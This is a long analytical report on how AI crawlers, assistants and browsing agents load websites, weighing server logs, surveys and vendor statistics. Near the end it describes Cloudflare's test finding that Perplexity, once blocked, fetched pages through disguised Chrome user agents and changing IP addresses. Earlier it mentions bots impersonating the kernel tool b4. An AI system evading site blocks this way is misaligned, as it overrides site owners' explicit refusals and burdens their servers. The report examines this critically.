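At 40,000 requests a minute, the site would receive 58 million a day, about eight times the 7 million in the same post. Ryabitsev doesn't reconcile the two numbers, but the higher one may describe a peak. He writes that the crawlers come in waves and that the real graph is much spikier than a flat 20%, which could also explain why he once lost a third of his capacity.

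He says his estimate that about 2% of requests are legitimate depends on "a bunch of generous assumptions". Two per cent of 6 million is 120,000 requests a day. If those requests alone occupied 2.5 cores, each would take 1.8 seconds, nearly three times as long as a scraper's request. Either legitimate visitors open pages that take much more processing, or the two figures measure different things. It's FOSS and Pinggy describe the 2% as human, but Ryabitsev-Prime notes that his "legit" category also includes plenty of bots, such as link checkers and programs that fetch previews.

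He can tell scrapers from other visitors only afterward, from the logs, because a scraper's address makes three to five requests and never comes back. He looks at how old the requested commits were, which forks they came from and what else the address fetched. An address that requests one eight-year-old commit from an abandoned fork probably doesn't belong to a developer at work, but the server has already built the page by the time he checks.

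Ryabitsev infers who is behind the traffic from motive. The kernel's history is a large body of expert writing, most of it older than AI-generated text, and developers of language models have good reason to want it. That makes AI training the likely purpose, but one reply in his thread concedes that this is "a best guess based on limited available information". In one case, the bots' operator had studied the target. On the kernel's mailing-list archive, Ryabitsev caught a group of bots posing as b4, a tool that kernel developers use there, but the real b4 behaves so distinctively that he could easily ban them.

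This load doesn't usually take git.kernel.org down. Scrapers, clones and browsing together occupy fewer than 30 of the 90 cores, and Ryabitsev writes that the site will probably feel quick to a visitor. The site's outages tend to come from badly designed testing systems, which have nothing to do with collecting data for AI. These systems download the code automatically each time they check a change, and some request shallow clones (copies without the full history) from 20 machines at once. For each clone, the server has to collect about a gigabyte of scattered data, compress it and hold it in memory until the download ends.

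Ryabitsev is switching off features on the site to reduce the number of pages bots can request, and he has warned developers that they will lose some functions unless they log in.

### Small databases

The Community Science Institute offers its water-quality data for bulk download and lets anyone use it, even to train AI models. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* estimates that AI bots make up 80–95% of the Institute's traffic. It also reports that the site received 150,000 page requests in 20 days and became slow for human users. The Institute's *Terms of Use* (2025) now discourage all crawlers, because even well-behaved ones "can still collectively cause serious performance degradations".

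The Logrip study also tests a way to filter the traffic. Its software flags addresses, or groups of neighbouring addresses, that behave mechanically, for example by fetching pages for more than six hours a day. Blocking them would have removed 94% of the Institute's traffic. This figure is not independent confirmation of the original estimate, because both come from looking for the same patterns in the same log. The better evidence is that two real servers became more responsive as soon as their operators applied the block lists. The study acknowledges that its method does not show whether visitors collect data for search engines, databases or AI training.

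The-Numbers.com has published box-office figures since 1997. Its founder, Nash (2026), reports in *Reverse Engineering AI* that the site gets one to two million page requests a day. Nash attributes about 10% of them to people, 80% to crawlers and 10% to AI systems looking something up for a user. The 80% includes Google's and Bing's crawlers, so it isn't a figure for AI alone.

Nash told Follows that the traffic grew in two steps. The first came with AI training crawlers in 2024, and the second came around December 2025, when he thinks AI agents arrived. From that December until early March, his team spent about 90% of its time keeping the old site online. The servers collapsed on 5 March 2026.

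The site was completely down for eight days, although Hackaday reported that it was "basically offline for a few months". On 13 March a skeleton version went up with the latest box-office figures, but three months later most of the old pages were still missing. The company didn't lose much income, because it earns its money from data licences and reports, but it has to rebuild its website from scratch.

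Crawlers may not have caused the final crash. The team found visitors looking for back doors among the ordinary requests in the logs. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses The Numbers to settle its bets on opening weekends, so anyone who saw the figures early could make money. Follows considers it plausible that someone was trying to do that, but neither Follows nor Nash knows who brought the server down. Hackaday, drawing on the same interview, reports more confidently that prediction-market bots were hammering the site.

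PPC Land's *PatronView blocks Amazon's AI crawler after 117,000 daily page reads* (2026) reports that bots made more than 99% of the requests over a year to the servers of PatronView, a database of donors to American museums. At 117,000 pages a day, Amazon's crawler could read the whole site of 1.5 million pages in 13 days.

### Were the sites badly built?

Some readers of these reports blame the forge software. One commenter at OSnews suspects that bots follow the links a forge generates for its own menus and get caught in loops, which also wastes the bot owners' money. On this view, a better forge would generate fewer links, and most of the trouble would disappear.

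The Community Science Institute's numbers give this objection some support. Its 7,500 requests a day average one every 11.5 seconds, fewer than a single crawler would send if it waited ten seconds between requests. A modern server should handle that easily. The requests may have come in bursts, or the pages may be unusually heavy, but the site evidently had very little spare capacity. The Numbers was running on some 160,000 source files, some of them nearly thirty years old. Even LWN, which Corbet considers "reasonably efficiently written", got rid of its delays partly by fixing its own bottlenecks.

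Varnish Software, which makes caching software, has built a demonstration for git.kernel.org. An ordinary cache keeps a separate copy of the same commit for each of the 922 forks. In the demonstration, cgit splits the page in two, so the server builds a small frame with the fork's name for each address but builds the part that takes the most work, the display of what changed, only once for all forks. If this worked perfectly on the real site, the 258,160 hours of processor time would shrink to about 280, plus the time needed to build the frames. The 14 cores could do that in less than a day.

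Sharing copies between forks wouldn't work perfectly. The demonstration shows one repository under 924 names, whereas real forks also contain commits of their own, and Varnish Software gives no results from real crawler traffic. Sharing also does little for comparisons of arbitrary commits, because with a trillion possible pairs, hardly anybody will request the same one twice. Still, it is a serious answer to the largest part of Ryabitsev's problem, and he is working on something similar himself by storing older commits as finished pages.

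Xe Iaso, the developer of Anubis, concedes part of the objection. The standard way to offer git repositories over the web starts a new program for every request. Iaso calls that model "fundamentally broken" in *Git's HTTP server side design does not scale*, written in December 2025 after Sourceware, which hosts several important free-software projects, had to switch off cloning over the web because many unknown visitors were cloning everything. Cloning takes far less server work than fetching every commit as a page, but enough careless visitors can still overload a server by cloning.

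The operators reply that their software worked well until the traffic changed. Ryabitsev thinks cgit was perfect when its visitors were people and crawlers that obeyed robots.txt. Nash's traffic was manageable for decades, and he could spot and block anyone who crawled too aggressively. Rebuilding also takes time that small projects don't have. EFF recommends caches and static pages but admits that its advice is "technically advanced and incomplete" and hopes that web software will eventually include such protection.

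Bad design can explain why one site fails at a load that another would survive, but not why the load rose at so many unrelated sites in the same two years. That widespread rise is good reason to believe that the operators are describing a real change. Their figures can't be added together, though, because Read the Docs counted terabytes, GNOME counted failed challenges and Ryabitsev counted processor cores.

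The reports are weakest on who is responsible. One OSnews commenter objected to calling unidentified visitors "AI scrapers". The commenter also checked two of SourceHut's web addresses and found that one had no robots.txt file and neither disallowed most AI bots. The commenter argued that a site should disallow bots before accusing them of ignoring its rules. That is a fair point about those two addresses, but a robots.txt file covers only its own host, and SourceHut keeps its git repositories on a different one.

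The same commenter runs several websites and sees far less traffic on them from known AI bots than from Google and Bing. The commenter wanted to know what made the other sites different. Complaints alone can't show this, because people whose servers can handle the traffic have little reason to complain.

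## How common the problem is: surveys and network-wide counts

In April 2025, two organisations ran surveys to find out how widespread the problem was. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which run online archives of research. The GLAM-E Lab, which works on making cultural collections openly available, surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Companies that handle traffic for many websites publish much broader counts, but these measure how many visitors are bots rather than how many servers the bots overload.

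### Two surveys from April 2025

*The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 responses to the COAR survey: 22 from Canada and the United States, 22 from Europe, 21 from other regions and one of unknown origin. Amell (2025), who summarised the results for a Canadian observatory of open-scholarship policy, writes that over 90% of these repositories had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week.

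A clear majority of the 66 repositories that answered the survey lost service, but accounts differ on how many. Slashdot's *Web-Scraping AI Bots Cause Disruption For Scientific Databases and Journals* gives roughly two-thirds, or about 44. Raskinet's University of Liège slides, *Impact des crawlers IA sur les archives ouvertes*, put repeated interruptions at 80%, or about 53. The figures may differ because the two accounts use different definitions of a slowdown and an interruption.

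Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, reports on a survey that the GLAM-E Lab sent to mailing lists for people who work on digital collections. The 43 responses came from Europe, North America and Oceania, and from organisations ranging from national libraries to small community groups. Thirty-nine respondents reported increased traffic. Of these, 27 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be involved, three thought they were not, and two had no way to measure it. Many respondents first learned about the bots when their site went down, but Weinberg's summary does not include the number of outages.

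The summary says the 27 blamed "AI training data bots", but the survey question printed above the chart of answers asked only about "bot traffic". Weinberg adds that attributing traffic is "more art than science". Google Analytics, which many sites use to count visitors, leaves bots out by default, and few institutions had counted bots any other way before something broke. Some relied on Cloudflare's figures, but some of these institutions doubted the figures because Cloudflare supplies them as part of its bot protection. The survey is therefore much better evidence that bots were causing trouble than that AI companies had sent them.

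The survey also found that respondents' experiences varied widely. One collection normally got about 500 visits a day, but about once a month it got around 10,000. Another respondent estimated that bots disrupted the site for about three minutes every day, and a third had seen a single swarm in five months. Weinberg notes that a server can go from 20% to 40% of its capacity without anyone noticing, whereas a jump to 90% or 100% can make it stop responding. Two institutions with the same bot traffic could therefore give opposite answers. Seven of the 43 respondents were taking no measures against bots.

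### How much self-selection could matter

Weinberg acknowledges that the results almost certainly have "a strong response bias", because people with bot trouble were more likely to answer. COAR's survey probably has the same bias. Its invitation, COAR (2025), began by describing bots aggressive enough to cause outages, which may have caught the attention of members who had recently had an outage.

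If affected institutions were five times as likely to respond as unaffected ones, the odds of being affected among respondents would be five times the true odds. The table shows both surveys' results corrected for this kind of bias, with COAR's "over 90%" taken as 90%. The response-rate multipliers are assumptions, since nobody knows the real one.

| How much likelier affected institutions were to respond | Repositories with aggressive bots (COAR) | Collections attributing a rise in traffic to bots (GLAM-E) |
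|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% | 63% |
| 3 times | 75% | 36% |
| 5 times | 64% | 25% |
| 10 times | 47% | 14% |

Even allowing for a strong bias, aggressive bots are a common problem among COAR's members. The GLAM-E result is less robust, and the true share could be a fairly small minority. Both surveys provide little evidence about ordinary business websites, because they covered institutions with large public collections, whose websites have far more pages to crawl than a restaurant's does.

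Nobody seems to have repeated either survey, so the figures are more than a year and a half old, and the traffic has changed a good deal since. COAR followed up with a website of advice for repository managers, which UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) announced in January 2026. A working group at OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, is collecting evidence from repositories during 2026 and plans to make a recommendation by the end of the year, according to OpenAIRE's *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories* (2026).

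### Are bots more than half of web traffic?

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, posted that "bots have now passed human traffic online" for the first time, and attributed this to fast-growing "agentic traffic". Some coverage went further, such as HotHardware's *AI bots are now dominating the web*, but the 57.5% figure it cited covers bots of every kind.

Cloudflare's wording can be read as saying that AI agents make up more than half of internet traffic. In the mid-2026 post *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", which they define as "more than 50% of traffic on the Internet is now non-human". Non-human traffic includes search engines, programs that check whether a site is up, and security scanners, as well as AI crawlers and agents.

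The number is also narrower than "traffic on the Internet". Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) reports that bots made 57.2% of "HTTP requests to HTML content", meaning requests for the text of web pages, without the images, scripts and other accompanying files. These are requests to Cloudflare's customers, and Weiss and colleagues say that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network.

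Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, objected that Cloudflare's public dashboard, Radar, shows about two-thirds human traffic when it includes all types of content. His flyingpenguin post, *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, calls the choice of the HTML-only figure a trick. He is right that the HTML-only figure doesn't describe the whole internet, but it is arguably a better guide to server load than the all-content figure, because the HTML page is usually what a server has to build, while images and scripts are mostly stored files.

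Confusing the two measures can create a false trend. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared the new figure with a 30% share nine months earlier and raised the possibility of 90% the following year. The 30% appears to be the share of all requests. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Radar, gives a bot share of about 30% on that measure.

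Cloudflare's earlier data also contradict the claim that bots first made most HTML requests in June 2026. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made an average of 43.5% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, so bots made about 56.5%. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that non-AI bots alone made half of HTML requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people. The human share rose to 47% by 2 December 2025 and fell back to about 43% by June 2026, though Cloudflare may sort visitors differently in its annual review and on its live dashboard. Prince told commenters that the data were messy and the exact turning point was hard to identify, according to HWSW's *Cloudflare*, a Hungarian report on the announcement.

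### Why the shares differ so much

Belson reports that AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, with a low of 2.4% in early April and a high of 6.4% in late June. Belson counts Googlebot separately because Google uses it for both search and AI training. Googlebot made another 4.5% of requests, which brings the total to 8.7%.

The data company 51Degrees found a higher share. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that AI bots made up 13% of web sessions in an analysis of more than three billion visits over the year to May 2026. The article appeared in September, a few months after the data ends. The share was much lower on the network of TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies. About one visit in 31 there, or 3.2%, came from an AI bot at the end of 2025. Search Engine Journal's *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*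 takes that figure from a report by the web host Kinsta.

Digital Applied (2026) cites a figure from the security company Imperva that bots of all kinds made up 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51%. Benjamin mentions an earlier estimate of 49% from Fastly.

| Company and period | What it counted | All bots | AI bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 average | Requests for HTML pages | 56.5% | 4.2%, or 8.7% with Googlebot |
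| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages | About 57% | No figure |
| Cloudflare, quarterly data | Requests for all content | About 30% | No figure |
| Imperva, 2025 | All web traffic, including apps and APIs | 53% | No figure |
| Fastly, earlier estimate | Web traffic | 49% | No figure |
| 51Degrees, year to May 2026 | Sessions | No figure | 13%, with Bing's crawler but not Google's |
| TollBit, end of 2025 | Visits | No figure | 3.2% |

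These numbers can all be right. Suppose bots request 57 pages and people request 43. If the bots take only the HTML, and each person's browser makes three requests per page for the HTML, images and scripts, the total is 57 bot requests and 129 human ones. The bots' share drops from 57% of pages to 31% of requests, almost exactly the gap between Cloudflare's two measures. Real browsers often load many more files than that, and some bots load them too, but the example shows that counting requests instead of pages could produce the gap.

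Counting sessions changes the result again, because a session can contain any number of pages. If each AI bot session had one page and all other sessions averaged 3.4, 51Degrees' 13% of sessions would be 4.2% of pages, the same as Cloudflare's figure. If each bot session had 100 pages, the share would be 81%. Benjamin doesn't define a session, so readers can't tell which is closer. A count of bytes would differ from both page and session counts, since a single request can fetch a large archive file.

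The total also depends on which companies' bots are counted as AI. 51Degrees left out Googlebot because nobody outside Google can separate its AI work from its search work, but it included Bing's crawler, which Belson says also serves both purposes. Without Bing's 1.35%, the total would be just under 12%. Amazon's crawler had the largest share, 4.1%, and Meta's had 2.9%. OpenAI had only 0.09%, which Benjamin suggests could be because it had already collected most of the open web. On Cloudflare's network, however, OpenAI's GPTBot was the second most active verified bot of 2025, after Googlebot. 51Degrees and Cloudflare probably see quite different websites.

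The largest uncertainty is disguised traffic. A crawler that poses as Chrome is counted as human if it goes undetected, and may be counted as a non-AI bot if a company detects it but doesn't know its purpose. Benjamin says the same about crawlers run by outside firms that collect data for AI companies, which 51Degrees would count as other bots or as people. Cloudflare's 4.2% therefore covers only recognised AI bots and probably underestimates AI crawling. The non-AI bot category, at 47.9%, is large enough to include much more of it.

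People's use of AI can also be counted as automated traffic. If someone asks an assistant a question and it runs 20 searches, a server receives 20 automated requests on behalf of one person. Sandi Besen of IBM gives this example in IBM's *The web's top user?*. In the same piece, Rynne Whitnah, also of IBM, says the Cloudflare ratio has "a lot of asterisks".

None of these percentages measures how much work servers do to handle the requests. Even an accurate measure of bots' share of traffic could greatly understate the load they put on a server, as Wikimedia's cache misses showed.

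### Training, search and users' questions

Two sets of figures for the share of AI crawling done for training appear to contradict each other, although both come from Cloudflare. Reports often put the share at about 80%. Kinsta's report uses that number, and Cloudflare (2025) gave "nearly 80%" for July 2025. Weiss and colleagues write that training accounted for 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the share jumped from 22% to nearly 80% within a few months and then fell to 52%.

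The most likely explanation is that the lower figures include crawlers with several purposes, such as Googlebot, and the higher ones leave them out. In June 2026, these mixed-use crawlers made over 36% of the requests. Training accounted for 52% of the requests with them included and 81% without them.

The newest breakdown, for July to September 2026, is almost the same. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports Radar figures of about 47% for training and 11.92% for search and user actions combined. The mixed-use share below is 100% minus the other four shares.

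| Purpose, third quarter of 2026 | Share of all verified AI crawler requests | Share without mixed-use crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 47% | About 78% |
| Mixed use | About 39% | Excluded |
| Search | 8.3% | 14% |
| User action | 3.7% | 6% |
| Undeclared | 1.6% | 3% |

Training's share may therefore have risen from 22% to 52% with little increase in crawling for training. Googlebot, the largest mixed-use crawler, peaked at 11% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in late April 2025 and fell to 5% by the end of the year. When mixed-use crawling falls, every other category's share rises, even if the crawlers in those categories fetch no more pages.

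The combined share of search and user actions rose from 3.14% in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.51% in the second quarter of 2026, and then to 11.92%. Most of the increase came from search. User actions, Cloudflare's term for user-triggered fetches, roughly doubled their share in a year. According to Belson, their volume grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, though they started from the lowest level of the three purposes.

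These figures offer little support for Prince's explanation that agents tipped the balance. Even if AI crawlers, including Googlebot, had doubled their 2025 share of HTML requests to about 17%, and 3.7% of those requests were user actions, user actions would make up only 0.6% of all HTML requests. This estimate covers only bots that Cloudflare has verified. An agent that drives an ordinary browser and doesn't identify itself could be counted in any category, including human traffic.

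### How fast AI traffic is growing

Companies that count AI bot traffic mostly agree that it is growing, but not on how fast. 51Degrees reports a 62.5% increase, which is the rise in AI bots' share of traffic from 8% to 13%. If all other traffic had stayed the same, the number of AI bot visits would have grown by 72%, and by more if other traffic also grew. Kinsta reports that AI bot traffic rose by 300%, or fourfold, over a year.

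AI bot requests on Fastly's network rose by around 30% between January and May 2026, about 6.5 times as fast as human traffic, according to *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026). This implies that human traffic grew by nearly 5%.

AI crawling rose less steadily in Cloudflare's 2025 data. GPTBot was very active in June but finished November only slightly above its level at the start of the year. Anthropic's ClaudeBot doubled its crawling in the first half of the year but ended only about 10% up. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, fell from 14.1% of AI crawling to 2.4% in a year, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). An operator who blocked the busiest AI crawler one year might therefore be blocking a minor one the next.

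If declared training crawlers grew so little over 2025, they can't easily explain all the new complaints that year. Some of them may have arisen because crawlers reached more sites. Some of Weinberg's respondents had seen large spikes as early as 2021, while others saw their first in February or March 2025. Disguised crawlers, which would not appear in these counts under their own names, are another plausible cause.

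AI crawling is also spread unevenly across industries. In October 2025, retail and computer software companies received just over 40% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare recorded, so the libraries and volunteer projects that complain most may not be the most heavily crawled. They may instead have less spare capacity, have more pages that a server must build on request, or be more willing to discuss their problems in public.

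### The counters' commercial interest

Most of the companies behind these numbers sell protection from bots or a way to charge them. Cloudflare sells both, and Weiss and colleagues go straight from the growth of non-human traffic to the tools Cloudflare offers site owners. Fastly and Imperva sell bot protection. TollBit earns money when AI companies pay for access, and 51Degrees sells technology that helps websites identify what kind of device or program is visiting.

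HWSW reports the criticism that Cloudflare benefits from drawing attention to bots, but notes that this doesn't make its data wrong. Cloudflare also published an AI share of only 4.2%, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat from AI would be unlikely to publish. Its interest in drawing attention to bots is easier to see in how it presents the data. For example, Prince chose the measure on which bots have a majority and attributed that majority to agents.

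Outsiders can't easily check the counts, because each company applies its own detection system to its own customers' traffic. The estimates of AI bots' share of web traffic, the growth rates and the split by purpose all depend on those systems. Every count this broad seems to come from a company with a product to sell.

The evidence of damage depends less on Cloudflare. Repository managers could see for themselves that their servers had stopped responding, although some of Weinberg's respondents used Cloudflare's figures to decide that bots were the cause. Wikimedia measured its own cache misses, and the administrator of git.kernel.org counted the processor cores that scrapers kept busy on his machines.

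## Requests made by AI assistants and browsing agents

User-triggered fetches make up only a few per cent of the AI crawler requests that Cloudflare can identify, but they load a server differently from a bulk crawl. To answer one question from a user, an assistant may open dozens of pages within seconds, sometimes all on the same small site.

### How one question becomes many requests

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a tent that costs under €200 and fits in a bicycle bag. The assistant writes several search queries, reads the results and opens the most promising pages, often several at once. If a shop's page doesn't give the tent's packed size, the assistant may follow a link to the specifications or search again with different wording. It stops when it has enough information to answer, and repeats the process when the next person asks.

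If a research agent runs 20 searches for one question, as in the example from IBM, and opens three results from each, it fetches 60 pages. The load on each site is negligible if the pages are on 60 different sites, but when the question is about a particular shop or wiki, or only a few sites cover the subject, most of the requests go to the same server. Google describes fetchers as programs that "typically make a single request on behalf of a user". That description fits a link preview much better than an agent answering a shopping question.

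As *FP-Agent* explains, a browsing agent works in steps. A language model receives the current state of the page, either as code or as an annotated screenshot, and chooses an action such as a click. Software carries out the action in the browser, and the model then receives the updated page. The seven agents in that study booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum thread, usually in under three minutes per task. At that pace, one agent probably puts little more load on an online shop than one customer does. An assistant that fetches pages directly can skip the images and scripts, but it can also request many pages at once.

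### Twenty requests to a small Czech shop

In April 2026, Lupa.cz's *AI agenti zaplavují internet* described a test that Václav Skála of the Czech hosting company vshosting ran on a simple online shop. He asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, to recommend a gift that met some invented requirements, and it sent the shop about 20 requests at once, going through different categories and opening products. Skála said a human customer would have clicked from page to page and read something on each.

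He acknowledged that twenty requests are trivial for a simple site. He was more worried about servers that host a thousand domains, where simultaneous questions about several shops can use up all the server's resources.

The load on a server depends on how quickly requests arrive as well as how many there are. For example, a hypothetical server that hosts several online shops, has eight processor cores and needs 0.2 seconds of one core's time to build a page can build 40 pages a second. If ten customers each open 20 pages over ten minutes, the server receives an average of one request every three seconds and uses less than 1% of its capacity. If ten AI assistants request the same number of pages within one second, the server needs five seconds to build them, and visitors to the other shops have to wait.

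One question put to one assistant is thin evidence, and Skála offered it only as an illustration. His company's evidence of server strain covers bots of every kind. In February, one client turned off its bot protection to test whether it was necessary. The server's load jumped at once, and when the client turned the protection back on twelve days later, the server was using twelve processor cores instead of the usual five. Nobody separated assistants from crawlers in that traffic, and vshosting has an interest in the result because it provides the protection.

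### How the load differs from a bulk crawl

Bulk crawls usually generate more requests than AI assistants do. Balistas, a Czech shop selling weapons that don't require a licence, noticed that its site was slowing down even though it had no more visitors. It traced the load to Meta's AI bot, which made up to 150,000 requests a day to the Czech version alone, or 1.7 a second if spread evenly, according to Lupa.cz's *E-shopy jsou pod náporem AI botů*. It would take 7,500 questions like Skála's to produce the same daily total.

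The operator of a training crawler can slow it down or run it at night, but an AI assistant fetches pages while a user waits. If the assistant paused for ten seconds between requests, as the sample robots.txt file specifies, fetching Skála's 20 pages would take more than three minutes.

Assistants also request the same page more often than crawlers do. A well-designed crawler has little reason to fetch a page twice in one pass, but if an assistant keeps no copy, 1,000 people asking about the same phone can cause 1,000 requests for its page. These repeat requests are fairly harmless because the website's cache can answer all but the first. A cache doesn't help in this way when a crawler works through old page revisions.

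The need for fresh information reduces that advantage. A training crawler can use last week's copy of a product page, but a shopper asking about today's price or stock needs a current one, so a shop may cache such pages only briefly. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that 77% of AI agents' traffic in 2025 went to product search pages, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Search pages are hard to cache because each combination of words and filters usually has its own address and needs its own database query.

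Scheduled agent tasks repeat these bursts without anyone present. If someone tells an agent to check every hour whether a jacket has become cheaper, and each check opens 20 pages, that one instruction sends the shop 480 requests a day and 14,400 in a month. The checks may continue for weeks after the person has bought the jacket. If 1,000 people schedule a daily check for eight in the morning, 20,000 requests arrive together, and the eight-core server from the earlier example needs more than eight minutes to process them.

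Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) compares the spread of agents to the Cambrian explosion, when animal life diversified rapidly. But nobody seems to have published a count of requests from scheduled or always-on agents. A website would struggle to count these requests because a single request looks the same whether or not a person is waiting for the answer.

### The IETF's Datatracker

The standards body IETF had trouble with automated traffic on its own servers. Ermert reports in *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers* that ChatGPT's requests to the IETF Datatracker, where engineers follow draft standards through the approval process, rose by 4,000% within a year.

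The same article says that the IETF receives 3.23 billion requests a month and immediately discards 3.23 billion, which can't be right. The figures come from a five-minute talk in Madrid by Robert Sparks, who is in charge of the IETF's information technology. The minutes from the IETF (2025) record none of them, only that there was no time for questions, but the slides do. Sparks, in *Automated Traffic Affects IETF Services*, gives these totals for 14 June to 14 July 2025:

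| | All IETF web services | Datatracker only |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 3.5 billion | 70.9 million |
| Refused immediately as junk | 3.23 billion | Not given |
| Answered from the cache | 82 million | 21.7 million |
| Answered by the IETF's own servers | 29.8 million | 18.7 million |
| Counted as bots | 20 million | 7.4 million |

ChatGPT made at most 7.4 million requests to the Datatracker that month, or just under three a second, because that was the total for all bots. A 4,000% rise is a 41-fold increase, so ChatGPT's requests rose from a low base of at most 180,000 in the same month a year earlier, or about four a minute. ChatGPT was the most active bot on the Datatracker, according to Ermert, but its requests were at most about a tenth of the site's traffic.

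Sparks warns against comparing the two years too closely. Between them, the IETF moved most of its services off a single server and began building complicated pages in advance. His yearly comparison counts only the requests that the Datatracker's own server answered, so changes to the cache would alter the result even if ChatGPT had requested the same number of pages. It's also unclear whether "ChatGPT" means only ChatGPT-User or includes OpenAI's training crawler. The case is good evidence that requests from OpenAI grew quickly, but weaker evidence that users' questions caused the growth.

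### Measurements of agents in 2026

Companies that track AI agents report very different growth rates for agent traffic, and one reported a decline. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites HUMAN Security's finding that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, although training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic. DataDome, another bot-detection company, measured a 45% rise in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*. The CDN company Akamai saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after Cyber Week, the November 2025 shopping season.

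HUMAN Security's figure works out at a threefold increase every quarter for a year, far above DataDome's 45%. Agents were so rare at first that a modest number of new ones could produce a very large percentage increase. The decline at Akamai may be partly seasonal, since retail sites receive much of this traffic, but a dip in shopping wouldn't easily explain a fall in almost every other industry. The three companies also have different customers, and each uses its own definition of an agent.

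TollBit tracks the simpler fetches that assistants make while answering a question. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, these rose by about 33%, while training crawls fell by about 15%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The 33% rise is much smaller than the 7,851% figure and probably better reflects what an ordinary publisher saw in its logs.

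### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

A public dispute arose in August 2025 over whether robots.txt should apply to these requests. Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages even though they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, with firewall rules.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on several domains the company had newly bought, which no search engine had indexed and which it had not made publicly discoverable. Cloudflare gave each site a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. When its staff asked Perplexity questions about the sites, Perplexity answered with details of their content.

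When the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, Cloudflare saw requests labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and both the addresses and the networks changed over time. When Cloudflare blocked these requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and relied on other websites.

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and served a block page instead, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no sign of disguised requests afterwards. This comparison makes the Perplexity result more convincing because it shows that an assistant can obey a block under the same conditions.

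The new domains are the strongest part of the design because hardly anyone else knew they existed, so Cloudflare could be fairly sure that its own questions had caused the visits. For the same reason, the test is evidence of pages being fetched in response to questions, not of bulk crawling. Cloudflare separately estimated that the disguised visitor made 3 to 6 million requests a day. It did this by applying a fingerprint, built with machine learning and network signals, to traffic across its whole network.

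Perplexity disputed that estimate, saying that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. That would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare blamed on it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because neither company's logs are public. Even if Perplexity is right about the volume, that wouldn't explain how it obtained the contents of the test sites.

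Perplexity also argued that rules for traditional crawlers shouldn't govern its visits, which it described as real-time fetches much like those of a browser or an email program, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search fight*. In iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity adds that a company unable to tell "a helpful digital assistant from a malicious scraper" shouldn't decide which traffic is legitimate. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal thought Perplexity had made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate visits.

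The browser comparison may justify ignoring robots.txt, but it is a poor argument for changing the user agent and IP address after a firewall refuses access, as Cloudflare says happened. An ordinary browser doesn't do this when it is blocked.

Disguised requests matter less for server load than the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity suggests. Cloudflare saw the disguised traffic on tens of thousands of domains. Even 6 million requests a day across only 20,000 domains would average 300 per site, or about one every five minutes. Perplexity's declared agent, Perplexity-User, was making 20 to 25 million requests a day.

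### What the four companies promise

The companies' positions still differ widely in late 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* covers Perplexity's policy as well as those of the other three.

| Company | Name of the fetcher | Does robots.txt apply? | Related statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | It "may not apply" | Does not use it to crawl automatically |
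| Google | Google-Agent and others | Generally not | A user requested the fetch |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not | A user requested the fetch |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | Will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs |

OpenAI's wording leaves site owners unsure whether ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt. It did in Cloudflare's test, but in the first half of 2026 TollBit recorded it visiting disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in the file. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, including those that OpenAI's policy allows.

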